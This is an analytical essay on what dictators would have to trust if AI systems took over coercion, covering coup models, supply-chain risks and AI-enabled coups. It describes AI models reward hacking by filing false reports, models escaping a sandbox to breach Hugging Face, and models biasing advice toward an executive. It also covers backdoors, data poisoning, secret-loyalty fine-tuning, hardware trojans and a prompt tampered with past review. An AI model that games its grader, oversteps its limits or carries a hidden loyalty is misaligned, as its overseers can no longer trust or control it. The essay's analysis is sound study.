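# Who Vouches for Machine Enforcers: Rulers' Dependence on AI Developers, Chip Suppliers and Engineers

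## What is a ruler's loyalty problem, and what would machine enforcers change?

Every government relies on soldiers, police and prison guards to use force on its behalf, and on officials to decide whom to arrest. Authoritarian rulers depend on these people more than most governments do and have more to fear from them, because forces that can put down a revolt can also carry one out. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) may let machines take over some of this work. A machine enforcer is an AI system that carries out coercion for a state or decides whom to coerce. The term covers software that selects suspects as well as armed drones. Several regimes already use such systems for parts of the job, but none is known to have handed coercion over to them entirely. A ruler who went further would have to trust machines whose inner workings he cannot judge, made and maintained by people he may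 not know.

Such machines appeal to a ruler because of a weakness in the human arrangement, which economists and political scientists have studied closely.

### Guardians who can turn

An employer cannot watch a salesman on the road, and the salesman may prefer resting to selling. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who wants something different and whom the principal can only partly observe. The usual remedy is a contract that ties pay to results, with courts to enforce it. No court can enforce a contract between a ruler and his generals, and the generals have the weapons. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, who is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model of dictators and their right-hand men, points out that this case is unusual because the agent can try to become the principal.

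Rulers therefore face the guardianship dilemma. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, but weakening it may leave him unprotected. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, cite a count by which coups caused more than two-thirds of the extraconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that soldiers can also betray a ruler by declining to put down an uprising. On his account, dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have little motive to save the old one.

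McMahon and Slantchev doubt that the dilemma is as hard as it looks, and their model shows what a ruler needs to know about a human guardian. A general with competence θ and resources *m* has a θ*m* / (θ*m* + *n*) chance of beating an opponent with resources *n*. If he stays loyal, he keeps *b*, his share of the benefits of the existing order. If he takes over, he gets 1, but attempting a coup reduces his payoff by *c*. Whoever is then in charge faces a threat from outside the government. The coup succeeds with probability *p*, and the general's army afterwards defeats the outside threat with probability *q*. Loyalty is therefore worth *qb* to him and a coup is worth *pq* − *c*, so he attempts one only if *q*(*p* − *b*) is greater than *c*. More resources raise both *p* and *q*, which is the dilemma. But a more serious outside threat lowers *q*, which makes a coup less attractive because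 he is more likely to lose power soon afterwards.

A ruler who knows how serious a threat is can set pay and resources to keep the general loyal, though this sometimes means a weaker army. The problem arises when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If the ruler arms the general for a large threat that turns out to be small, the general may use those resources to stage a coup.

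### Dictators and their viziers

The same fear affects whom a ruler appoints. Rulers tend to accept less competent subordinates in exchange for more loyal ones, a pattern called the loyalty-competence trade-off. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, derived it from a game between a dictator and his chief minister. According to Gehlbach, this was the first formal model of the trade-off in autocracies.

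In this model, a ruler hires a vizier to guard him against enemies and chooses how competent a vizier to hire. When an enemy appears, the vizier judges whether the enemy is strong or weak, and competence means the ability to judge this correctly. The vizier can then act against the enemy or betray the ruler by doing nothing. The ruler can reward loyalty and punish treason only if he survives.

In an invented example, half of all plots are strong and succeed nine times in ten if the vizier stands aside, while the other half are weak and succeed one time in ten. A vizier who stands aside gains 10 if the plot succeeds and loses 20 if it fails. If he cannot tell strong plots from weak ones, he sees an even chance of success, so treason is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 to him and he stays loyal. If he can recognise a strong plot, he expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 from joining it, and he stands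 aside unless loyalty is worth more to him. This sharper vizier still stays loyal against weak plots, but he fails the ruler against strong ones, when the ruler most needs him.

Harsher threats do little to fix this. Doubling the penalty to 40 cuts the sharp vizier's expected gain only from 7 to 5, because he would suffer it in just the one case in ten where the ruler survives to impose it. Threats alone would deter him only if the penalty exceeded 90, while anything above 10 deters the dull vizier. A ruler's threats are therefore weakest against the people best placed to see that he is about to fall. Egorov and Sonin conclude that rulers, especially weak and vulnerable ones, hire mediocre men. McMahon and Slantchev explain in their summary of the model that rulers do not hire complete fools, because a vizier who cannot recognise a weak enemy wastes resources on him. In a later paper, Egorov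 and Sonin add that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises what he stands to lose, which leads him to put still more weight on loyalty.

In a 2013 Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, Sonin called this a "toy model", good for a rough idea but often impractical for precise forecasts. McMahon and Slantchev find it strange that a vizier's competence in this model has no bearing on whether he defeats the enemy. In their own model, competence costs the ruler nothing but resources do, so he does better to hire an able officer and give him less to work with. The two pairs seem to have different jobs in mind. A general's skill lies largely in fighting, which a ruler can limit by rationing his ammunition. It's hard to limit a security chief's skill in the same way, because he judges who is dangerous and the ruler relies on that judgment. The trade-off between loyalty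 and competence ought to be most severe in security work, which is also where governments have so far found AI most useful.

### How rulers have judged loyalty

Rulers use more than pay and threats to keep their own armed forces from overthrowing them. These measures are called coup-proofing, and *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria used them. Their rulers had reason to fear coups. Between March 1949 and the end of 1980, plotters attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states, and half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad carried out the last of these and was still in power when Quinlivan wrote.

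Such a regime rests on what Quinlivan calls a community of trust, a group bound by family, tribe or sect whose members will act together. Saddam Hussein drew on his own tribe, about 0.1 per cent of Iraqis, and more widely on Sunni Arabs. Asad drew on the Alawites, a religious minority of about 12 per cent of Syrians. Kinship and sect are useful signs of loyalty because a man cannot easily fake or change them, and because they tie his fortunes to the ruler's. But relying on them limits how many people a ruler can recruit. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, Syria would have had 13.7 Alawite personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. Holding down a population in open conflict can take 20. This shortage is one reason some rulers have hired foreign guards.

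For everyone outside the circle there is surveillance and rivalry. The three regimes built a second armed force alongside the regular army, so that a plotter would have to beat or win over both. They also set up several security agencies with overlapping duties, each watching the army and the other agencies and each with its own line to the leadership. Informers belong to the same method: a conspiracy needs conversation, and somebody may report it. (The regimes also encouraged professional skill in the regular army, which sits awkwardly with the idea that dictators always prefer mediocrity.)

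An officer who has taken part in a massacre has reason to fear whoever replaces the ruler, so a ruler may bind officers to him by making sure they share the guilt. Similarly, in Paine's model, a competent army stays loyal only when the movement outside the regime is so radical that it threatens every member of the regime's elite.

None of this transfers to a machine. It has no relatives or sect, faces no trial under the next government, and doesn't need to recruit co-conspirators before it acts. Two battalions of drones running copies of one model would not check each other as rival units do, because a flaw or hidden instruction in one would also be in the other. A ruler can threaten to delete or retrain a system, but whether the threat affects its behaviour depends on the system's goals, which are what the ruler is trying to find out. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler knows the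 general's group, competence and resources before appointing him, and can work out when he would turn. A ruler who relies on a machine lacks this knowledge of the guardian.

### What a model is, and why nobody can read its loyalty

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in numbers that stand for a text, a photograph or a sensor reading and puts out numbers that stand for the next word, the name that goes with a face, or a command to a motor. How it turns input into output depends on numbers called weights, and a large model can have hundreds of billions of them. A computer sets the weights through training, and no person chooses them one by one. Training typically starts from random weights. The computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves them all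 a little. It repeats this with an enormous number of examples. For a language model, the kind behind chatbots, the longest stage of training is usually predicting the next piece of a text.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task or user. The developer (the organisation that trained the model), or anyone else who holds the weights, can train the model on examples of good answers, or score its answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. For example, an interior ministry could fine-tune a model on thousands of cases in which the model carries out the president's orders and refuses everyone else's.

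The ministry would get a disposition rather than a rule, meaning a tendency that extends to situations nobody has tested. Many different settings of a model's weights give the same answers on the training examples but different answers elsewhere. A model that obeys the president and one that obeys whoever controls the palace's communications behave identically in every test where the president controls them, but differently in a coup where someone else takes control of them.

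Ordinary software is easier to inspect than a model. If a programmer writes a line of code that makes a system act only on signed orders, a second programmer can find that line and see whether anyone has added an exception. In a model, any one tendency depends on very many weights, each of which also affects unrelated behaviour, so an inspector would learn almost nothing from reading them. Researchers can partly explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal activity, and the code around the model, such as a password check, can still be inspected like other software. But if the system's job is to judge who is a threat, that judgement depends on the weights.

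### Watching subordinates and replacing them

A ruler can try to solve his loyalty problem by using AI to watch his human subordinates or to do their work instead of them.

China has tried using AI to monitor its officials. Chen (2019), in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, a South China Morning Post report, described Zero Trust, a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with the Communist Party's internal control bodies. It cross-referenced more than 150 protected government databases to map officials' relationships and detect unusual events, such as a jump in savings, a new car or a contract bid in a relative's name. It then calculated the probability that the event was corrupt and alerted the authorities if that probability passed a set threshold. According to the report, the system had caught 8,721 government employees since 2012, most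 of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

The system ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1 per cent of the country's administrative area and mostly poor, remote places. One researcher said that the aim was to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats. Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county still switched it off. The system's researchers, who had an interest in it, attributed this to resistance, and the local governments did not reply to the newspaper. The researchers saw little or no hope of a national rollout. The system also still depended heavily on the people it monitored. Officials handed over their data reluctantly and under pressure, and disciplinary staff spent many hours labelling suspicious patterns by hand to train the system. One researcher conceded that it was poor at explaining how it reached a conclusion, and a party official who still used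 it said that humans always made the final decision.

Beijing kept pursuing the idea. Stefanie Kam of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reported in March 2025 that inspectors in the city of Suihua had used a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to find subsidy payments going to dead people. In another case, she wrote, the model traced a bribe network through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, a job that would have taken three months by hand. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes official guidelines for systems that look for rigged tenders. It also describes the case of a Zhejiang administrator whom investigators detained in January 2025 after AI flagged several projects. In these cases AI helps find the corruption, and people still make the arrests.

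Replacing human enforcers with machines would go much further than using machines to watch them. It would lift the limit that Quinlivan calculated for Syria, because a ruler could add enforcers without drawing on a small trusted community. It would also loosen the trade-off in Egorov and Sonin's model, but only if a machine could judge threats very well without exploiting them for its own gain. When a monitoring system fails, it misses a thief or accuses an honest clerk, and a person may notice before anything irreversible happens. There may be no one to catch the error in time if the machine itself makes the arrest or fires the weapon.

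### Machine enforcement in late 2026

Governments have gone furthest with software that sorts people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how China's pandemic health codes assigned people a calculated green, yellow or red status that could confine them to their homes. In 2022 local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. The Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. Iran installed cameras that use AI to detect women without the compulsory hijab. In these cases software helps decide whom to coerce, sometimes at an official's direction, and people carry out the coercion.

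Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such systems produce mostly false alarms because real threats are rare. If ten people in a million are real threats, and a system correctly classifies 99 per cent of both threats and innocents, it will catch nearly all of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be genuine. Raising the threshold for an alarm would spare more innocent people but miss more plotters. They say that no amount of processing power can change this, which is too strong, since the problem would nearly vanish if the system raised only one false alarm per million innocents. Their better argument is that such accuracy is out of reach in politics, because citizens change their habits once they know what the system looks for, and local officials doctor the data.

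Governments have also begun to promise AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps with little supervision. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that such agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. A year earlier, Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. The Emirati announcement is a plan and the Russian figure is an estimate, and both concern administration in general, not a machine police force.

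The war in Ukraine offers the closest example so far of machine soldiers. A June 2026 essay in the magazine Palladium describes an assault near Lyptsi in December 2024 in which a Ukrainian brigade took Russian positions with armed ground vehicles and aerial drones, which soldiers piloted remotely, with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. According to the essay, both sides have since fielded fully autonomous drones, and these have killed combatants. It also reports that humans remain predominant, that jamming is widespread, and that many drones trail fibre-optic cable to stay connected to a pilot. The essay is a secondary source, and it describes two armies fighting each other, not a ruler using autonomous weapons against his own population. That would be harder in at least one respect, because the targets wear no uniform.

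In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), the Harvard researcher Jie Lian grants that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but argues that "seeing is not enforcing". Somebody still has to break down the door, and the regime's men can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran in January 2026 supports his argument, because the regime's survival depended on whether armed men would shoot. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that protests broke out in all 31 provinces despite the cameras, and that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded thirty thousand.

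Lian's argument describes the present well but is weaker as a forecast, because it holds only while people carry out the final step of enforcement, and armed autonomous machines are meant to take over that step. A ruler with enough of them would no longer need to ask whether his soldiers would fire on a crowd, but he would need to know how the machines would respond to the order and who had been in a position to change their response.

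## Whom must a ruler trust when the enforcers are machines?

Suppose an interior ministry wants armed drones to patrol the capital during a curfew, identify people who break it and decide whether to fire on them. The ministry licenses a model from a foreign developer, which trained it on material from the web and data companies. A team at the ministry fine-tunes the model on the country's laws and chain of command. A contractor, called the integrator, connects the model to cameras, weapons and a radio link and writes its standing instructions. The model runs in a cloud company's data centre, on chips from another foreign firm, and somebody approves each new version before the ministry uses it.

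None of these people commands the drones, but several could change what the drones do, and others could watch them or shut them down.

| Who | Could they change its dispositions? | Could they watch it? | Could they stop it? | What would the ruler see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers | Yes, but mostly in narrow ways | No | Only with a planted trigger | Nothing, unless his staff search the training data |
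| Developer | Yes, in almost any way | Only if it hosts the model or receives records | Only if it hosts the model or controls updates | Test results and the developer's word |
| Fine-tuning staff | Yes | Only with access to the running system | Only with access to the running system | A model that passes his tests |
| Integrator | Yes, through instructions | Usually | Usually | Text and code that his programmers could read |
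| Those who approve updates | Yes, by letting an altered version through | Not from this role alone | Yes, with a faulty version | A routine update |
| Cloud host | Yes, if it can reach the weights | Yes, unless encryption prevents it | Yes, at once | An outage if it stops the model, but perhaps nothing if it watches |
| Chip and firmware maker | Only with knowledge of the model and later access | Only with a way to send data out | Yes | An intact model file, or what looks like a hardware fault |

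Whom the ruler must trust depends on how he sets up the system. If he owns the data centre, for example, he no longer needs the cloud company but has to trust his own technicians.

### Data, training and fine-tuning

Data suppliers have little control over a model, but they also need very little access to tamper with it. Developers train models on far more text than anyone can read, much of it from the open web. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites earlier work in which about 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, such as an unusual phrase. One could make the ministry's drones fail whenever a protester held up a certain sign. That would hurt the ruler, but it falls well short of loyalty to somebody else, because a loyal agent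 works out for itself what would help its principal.

The developer has far more control. Its staff choose the data, run the training and test the result, so they can shape almost any of the model's tendencies and decide what the records show. But after they hand over a copy of the weights, they can't access it unless the customer lets them.

Anyone who fine-tunes the model can also shape it, at much lower cost. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to favour one politician when a user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70 per cent of the test conversations designed to trigger this behaviour. They almost never favoured a different politician in this way, and otherwise they behaved normally. These were fairly small chatbots, and no security service was guarding the process. Still, a ruler who wants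 a foreign model to obey him needs a fine-tuning team, which could make the model obey someone else instead.

### Standing instructions, and an insider at xAI

The integrator can change how a model behaves without touching its weights. Most deployed language models work from a system prompt, a text that accompanies every request and tells the model what its job is and whom it serves. Small details in that text can matter. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), researchers had eight leading models recommend investments for a fictional company, with costs at the start and returns later. Over 5,757 trials, the models tilted their advice towards the personal interests of the executive they reported to, although nobody had told them to. A contractor who tells the drones' model that it reports to the interior minister might tilt it towards the minister in the same way, without writing anything that looks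 disloyal. (Whether such a tilt would survive a clash between the minister and the president is another matter, since the experiment was about investments.)

The integrator also writes the ordinary code that carries the model's decisions to the weapons. If that code dropped the ruler's orders during an emergency, even a perfectly loyal model could not carry them out. The ruler's own programmers could find such a flaw if they checked the code, but he would have to trust them.

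An insider may need to do very little to change how an AI system behaves, as a case from 2025 shows. On 14 May, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported the company's admission that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*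 noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

This account comes from xAI alone, and a company in that position has reason to blame a rogue employee. If it is accurate, one person with the right access changed a product in public use despite a procedure meant to prevent it. The change lasted only a few hours because it was clumsy and appeared in public conversations about baseball, where anyone could notice it. The people under the ministry's curfew would have no such view of the drones' instructions, and a change that affected only orders about one general or one district might go unnoticed until such an order was given. Because a prompt is plain text, a ruler could insist on reading his drones' prompt, and xAI did later publish Grok's, but reading it would not reveal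 a change to the weights.

### Updates and data centres

In a 2026 American court case, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, disputed whether Anthropic could still control a model after delivering it. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In a filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, it argued that Anthropic might disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic replied in an April filing that it had no view into models the Pentagon had deployed, no technical means of controlling them and no kill switch, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It added that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

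Each side was arguing its own case, but their claims conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's denial is about a copy already running inside the Pentagon's networks. The Pentagon also worried about changes made before delivery, a risk that recurs with every new version, and Anthropic's only answer to that is testing. A ruler could shut the developer out by running his own copy on a closed network and refusing all updates, but his enforcers would then grow outdated while his opponents learned their weaknesses.

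If a ruler accepts software updates for his drones, he depends on whoever approves them. These systems normally install only software with a valid digital signature, which protects them against outsiders. But someone who holds the signing key, or can persuade its holder to approve a file, may be able to replace the model controlling every drone on the same night, whereas nobody below the ruler in a human army can change every soldier's mind at once.

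The cloud company can cut the service off at any moment, and unless encryption prevents it, it can see the ministry's requests and the model's answers. For a regime that is choosing whom to arrest or shoot, those records are among its most dangerous secrets. The company may also be able to copy the model itself. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes research in which someone with physical access to the processors could extract an entire model from the unencrypted traffic between the processors and the rest of the computer. The ruler would still have his own copy and might never learn of the theft. The thief could then study the stolen copy to find situations in which the model misjudges.

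### What a chip maker could do

A chip multiplies and adds the numbers that software feeds into it, and its maker usually doesn't know which model those numbers belong to. Often the model doesn't exist yet when engineers design the chip. This limits what the maker can plant in advance.

The limit is not absolute. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, hid a dormant circuit in a commercial design for AI processors. They then computed a small set of replacement weights for one model that recognised traffic signs, and loaded them into the circuit. The system then mistook a stop sign for a right-of-way sign whenever the image contained a certain pattern. The model's file never changed, so no check of the file could have caught the tampering. But the attacker must alter the chip during design or manufacture, and later obtain the model and program chips already in use. The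 researchers thought states and multinational companies could do this.

Their traffic-sign model was also tiny. The 30 weights they replaced were 0.069 per cent of the total, so the model had only about 43,000. A language model with 100 billion weights is more than two million times larger, but size alone may not protect it. Earlier attacks that corrupted a language model's memory mostly made the model malfunction or removed its safety restrictions. *TFL* (2026) claims the first such attack that makes a language model give chosen answers to selected prompts while leaving most other answers unchanged. It changes fewer than 50 of the bits, or ones and zeros, that store the weights. Finding the right bits takes calculations on the model itself, so a chip maker would again need to know which model the customer was running. Even then, the chip maker would control only a few answers, which is much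 less than making the model loyal.

Stopping or slowing the model is much easier, because a hidden off-switch works whatever the chip is computing. Watching the model is harder, because the chip must send data out and a closed network may block it. The political argument about chips has mostly concerned these powers. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 would require chips to carry tracking technology and could allow remote kill switches. Chinese officials had alleged that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, already builds in such controls. Nvidia denied this in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that any secret control would help hackers.

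A customer can't easily check that denial. Warnecke and colleagues point out that modern chips have billions of transistors, so verifying that a chip matches its design is difficult, perhaps impossible. Trusting the maker's honesty isn't enough either, because a government could press a designer or factory to tamper with products for export, as *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) warned.

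A chip maker acting alone could mainly stop or slow a ruler's machines, and watch them if it had a way to get the data out. To change what the machines do, it would need a copy of the model, which an accomplice at the cloud company could supply, and a way back into the chips. That way in might be firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. Makers update firmware from time to time, and a ruler who installs the updates is trusting the chip maker again each time.

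### Thompson's compiler

A ruler who distrusts all outsiders could have his own programmers rewrite and inspect every line of the software, but he would still have to trust the tools they use. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed why in his Turing Award lecture.

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that a machine can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described altering a compiler so that it recognised Unix's login program and mistranslated it, making the program accept a password Thompson knew as well as the proper one. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this alteration, so he added a second. Programmers use the old version of a compiler to translate the source code of the new one, and when Thompson's compiler recognised its own source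 code, it put both alterations back in. He could then delete them from the source code, and anyone who compiled the clean version with his compiler would still get a corrupt compiler.

"You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," he concluded, especially code from companies that employ people like him. He used a compiler as his example but could have used any program that handles other programs. He said such a flaw is harder to detect at lower levels, and one in a processor's built-in instructions would be almost impossible to find.

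A doctoral dissertation later offered a partial answer to the problem in Thompson's lecture, called diverse double-compiling. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, this should produce exactly the same program as when it compiles itself, so a mismatch suggests that someone has.

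This test doesn't carry over well to AI models. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and the program that trained it, and the corruption may be in the data. Repeating the training would be enormously expensive and, because training includes random steps, would usually produce different weights even if everyone were honest. A mismatch therefore wouldn't prove tampering. The test would still help the ruler check the ordinary software around the model.

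### Open and secret loyalties

Developers increasingly use AI models to write code, generate training data and evaluate other models. Like Thompson's compiler, a model used in these ways could pass a flaw on to its successors.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes between singular and secret loyalties. An AI system with a singular loyalty openly obeys one person or a small group instead of the law or an institution. A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its owner while advancing somebody else's interests, like a human spy. The report uses the term "secret loyalty" only for systems that flexibly and reliably pursue the interests of whoever they really serve, so a backdoor triggered by only a few rare inputs doesn't count.

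In a democracy, a president whose robots obey only him is a danger to everyone else. An autocrat wants that arrangement, but he has to fear that his robots are secretly loyal to someone else, which routine tests may not detect.

Davidson and colleagues think an AI developer's own leaders are best placed to plant a secret loyalty in its systems. At present, this takes many skilled employees, some of whom might object or talk. Once AI systems can do AI research, a chief executive could have them do the work with no other human involved. He could also demand unmonitored use of the most capable models, and his employees would find it hard to refuse. Secretly loyal systems could then build the same loyalty into their successors, eventually including those used by the army. Outsiders would struggle to discover any of this if their own AI was weaker than the developer's or if they couldn't examine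 the developer's models closely.

Much of this argument depends on AI that does most of the research itself, which the report described as a future development. The report conceded in April 2025 that slipping a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would be "very difficult". In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said a company might not dare to try because somebody could keep a copy of the weights and find the loyalty five years later with a better test. Below the leadership, he thought the staff who give a model its personality in the last stages of training would be best placed to plant one, ideally with help from those who test it. If they could read the testers' code, they could train the model to pass and wouldn't need accomplices. He added that he didn't know much about how these companies are organised inside.

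A ruler who buys from abroad has less reason to worry that a developer's chief executive wants to control his country than that the executive might serve someone else's interests. According to the report, someone could plant a secret loyalty in an AI system on behalf of a government official or a foreign power. The developer's home government is the most likely beneficiary, since it can put pressure on the company and may have reason to want influence over a foreign army.

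### Ten thousand officers and thirty engineers

Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of people matters less than what each of them can reach. Every probability in it is invented.

Suppose a ruler orders 10,000 officers to clear a square, and each refuses with probability 0.1, independently of the others. About 9,000 will obey. With so many officers, that number varies little. Its standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30, so it will almost always lie between 8,900 and 9,100. The ruler can therefore plan for losing about a tenth of his force.

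Suppose the ruler now replaces the officers with 10,000 drones that share one model. Any of 30 engineers could corrupt that model, and each engineer is disloyal with probability 0.01, a tenth of the officers' rate. The probability that all 30 are loyal is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, which leaves about a 26 per cent chance that at least one is disloyal. A single disloyal engineer could turn the whole fleet against him or disable it.

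The obvious precaution is to stop anyone from changing the model alone. If two people must collude, the ruler is safe when only one engineer is disloyal. With 30 engineers, each with a 1 per cent chance of being disloyal, the probability of exactly one disloyal engineer is 30 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁹, or about 22 per cent. The remaining risk, that two or more are disloyal, is about 3.6 per cent. If three must collude, the risk falls to about 0.3 per cent. These figures overstate the danger in one respect, since disloyal engineers may lose their nerve, get caught or never find each other. But they also assume that the precaution works, and xAI has said that someone there got round it.

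Under the two-person rule, this ruler loses 3.6 per cent of his force on average, compared with 10 per cent when he relied on officers. But in any one case he loses either none of it or all of it, and if he loses all of it, he will probably die.

The calculation also treats each engineer's disloyalty as independent of the others', but a real grievance would spread. Suppose the engineers are normally all loyal, but there is a 5 per cent chance of an event that turns them against the ruler, such as a massacre in their home city. If it happens, each engineer is disloyal with probability 0.2. Any one engineer's overall probability of disloyalty is still 0.01. The chance that at least one is disloyal falls from 26 per cent to about 5 per cent, but the chance that at least two are disloyal rises from 3.6 per cent to about 5 per cent. The two-person rule therefore protects a ruler well against a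 lone traitor but hardly at all against a team that has turned on him together.

### When soldiers turn together

Officers' refusals aren't independent either, which is a serious objection to the comparison. In *Seizing Power*, a book Davidson described on AXRP, Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup depends on what soldiers expect one another to do. Few of them want to fight their own side, so each tries to join whoever looks likely to win. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that the army is with them. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers start to join them, even if most would have preferred the old ruler. Very small groups have succeeded. Davidson and colleagues cite coups by 60 soldiers in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and by ten in Ghana in 1981.

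A human force can therefore fail as a whole, much as a shared model can. If the 10,000 officers had a 5 per cent chance of all changing sides together, the ruler would be more likely to lose everything than with drones under the two-person rule and 30 independent engineers. A truly loyal machine would also keep obeying the ruler when he seemed to be losing, even after every human guard had fled. That gives a ruler who fears a sudden collapse a strong reason to prefer machines.

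Human defection spreads through talk, rumour and visible hesitation, so a ruler may have hours or days to arrest the ringleaders, raise pay, broadcast a denial or make concessions. It is also more likely when he already looks weak. By contrast, one engineer could plant a flaw in the drones' model while the ruler was popular and his army content, and the first sign of it might be that the drones did not move when ordered.

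The example also assumes that the whole fleet shares one model, which Davidson doubts will happen. He expects a real military to use hundreds of specialised AI systems in different kinds of equipment, and thinks it might be very hard to control them all through one hidden loyalty. But he also argues that plotters wouldn't need all of them, since a secretly loyal tenth could be enough if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Engineers could also fine-tune the different systems from one model or use one model to design them all. A varied fleet protects the ruler only if its models have separate origins, and he would have to ask the developers whether they do.

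## Can the developer itself vouch for what a model will do?

A developer can mislead a ruler by hiding what it knows, or by telling him everything it knows and being wrong. If he suspects that a company is hiding something, such as a secret loyalty, he can bribe one of its engineers, plant a spy among them or demand its internal test results. These methods achieve little when the engineers are honest but don't know the answer. Suppose a president asks the company behind his drones what the drones would do if his defence minister ordered them to arrest him. An honest engineer can describe how the company trained the model and how it responded in simulated arrests, but can only predict what the drones would do in a real one. In 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, found several times that such predictions can be unreliable.

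### Training rewards behaviour

A developer can write "obey only the president" in a model's instructions, but it can't write that directly into the weights. It has to reward behaviour and hope that the right disposition results. Reinforcement learning reinforces high-scoring attempts at a task. The grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores what the model did, or appeared to do, on the training tasks, so engineers have to infer the model's disposition and how it will act in other situations.

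Models sometimes find ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In a hypothetical example, a ministry trains its drones' model on simulated patrols, and the model completes 70 per cent of them. It earns one point for each patrol it reports as complete, unless the grader catches a false report, and nothing for a failure it admits. The grader catches half of the false reports. An honest model averages 0.7 points, while a model that reports every patrol as complete averages 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so training favours false reports.

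The ministry could subtract a penalty *P* for each false report that the grader catches. A false report would then be worth 0.5 − 0.5*P* on average, and training would discourage it only if *P* were greater than 1. If the grader caught one false report in ten, *P* would have to be greater than 9. Threats against a clever vizier are similarly weak because he is seldom caught. Even with a heavy penalty, the model might learn to avoid only the false reports that this grader catches, and it would get the same score as a model that had learned not to make any.

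### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* explains that the models were trying to complete a task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the incident showed why developers should not rely only on sandboxing, which isolates a model from other systems, to contain highly capable models.

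OpenAI had trained these models, held their weights and ran them on systems it controlled, so no customer would have been better placed to foresee what they would do. Yet after the breach it had to make major changes to its internal research systems to contain them. It paused some of its training for two weeks, and restarted a large training run on 28 August after tightening its security requirements. California has since sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", though that is one side's claim in a lawsuit.

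The agents overstepped their limits to pursue a goal that somebody had given them, not to serve a rival master. That might not reassure a ruler much. A model that he rewards for finding conspirators could break into his army's networks to find more, and his generals would probably assume that he had ordered it. If all his machines ran that model, a developer who was wrong about one would probably be wrong about the rest.

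### When a model recognises a test

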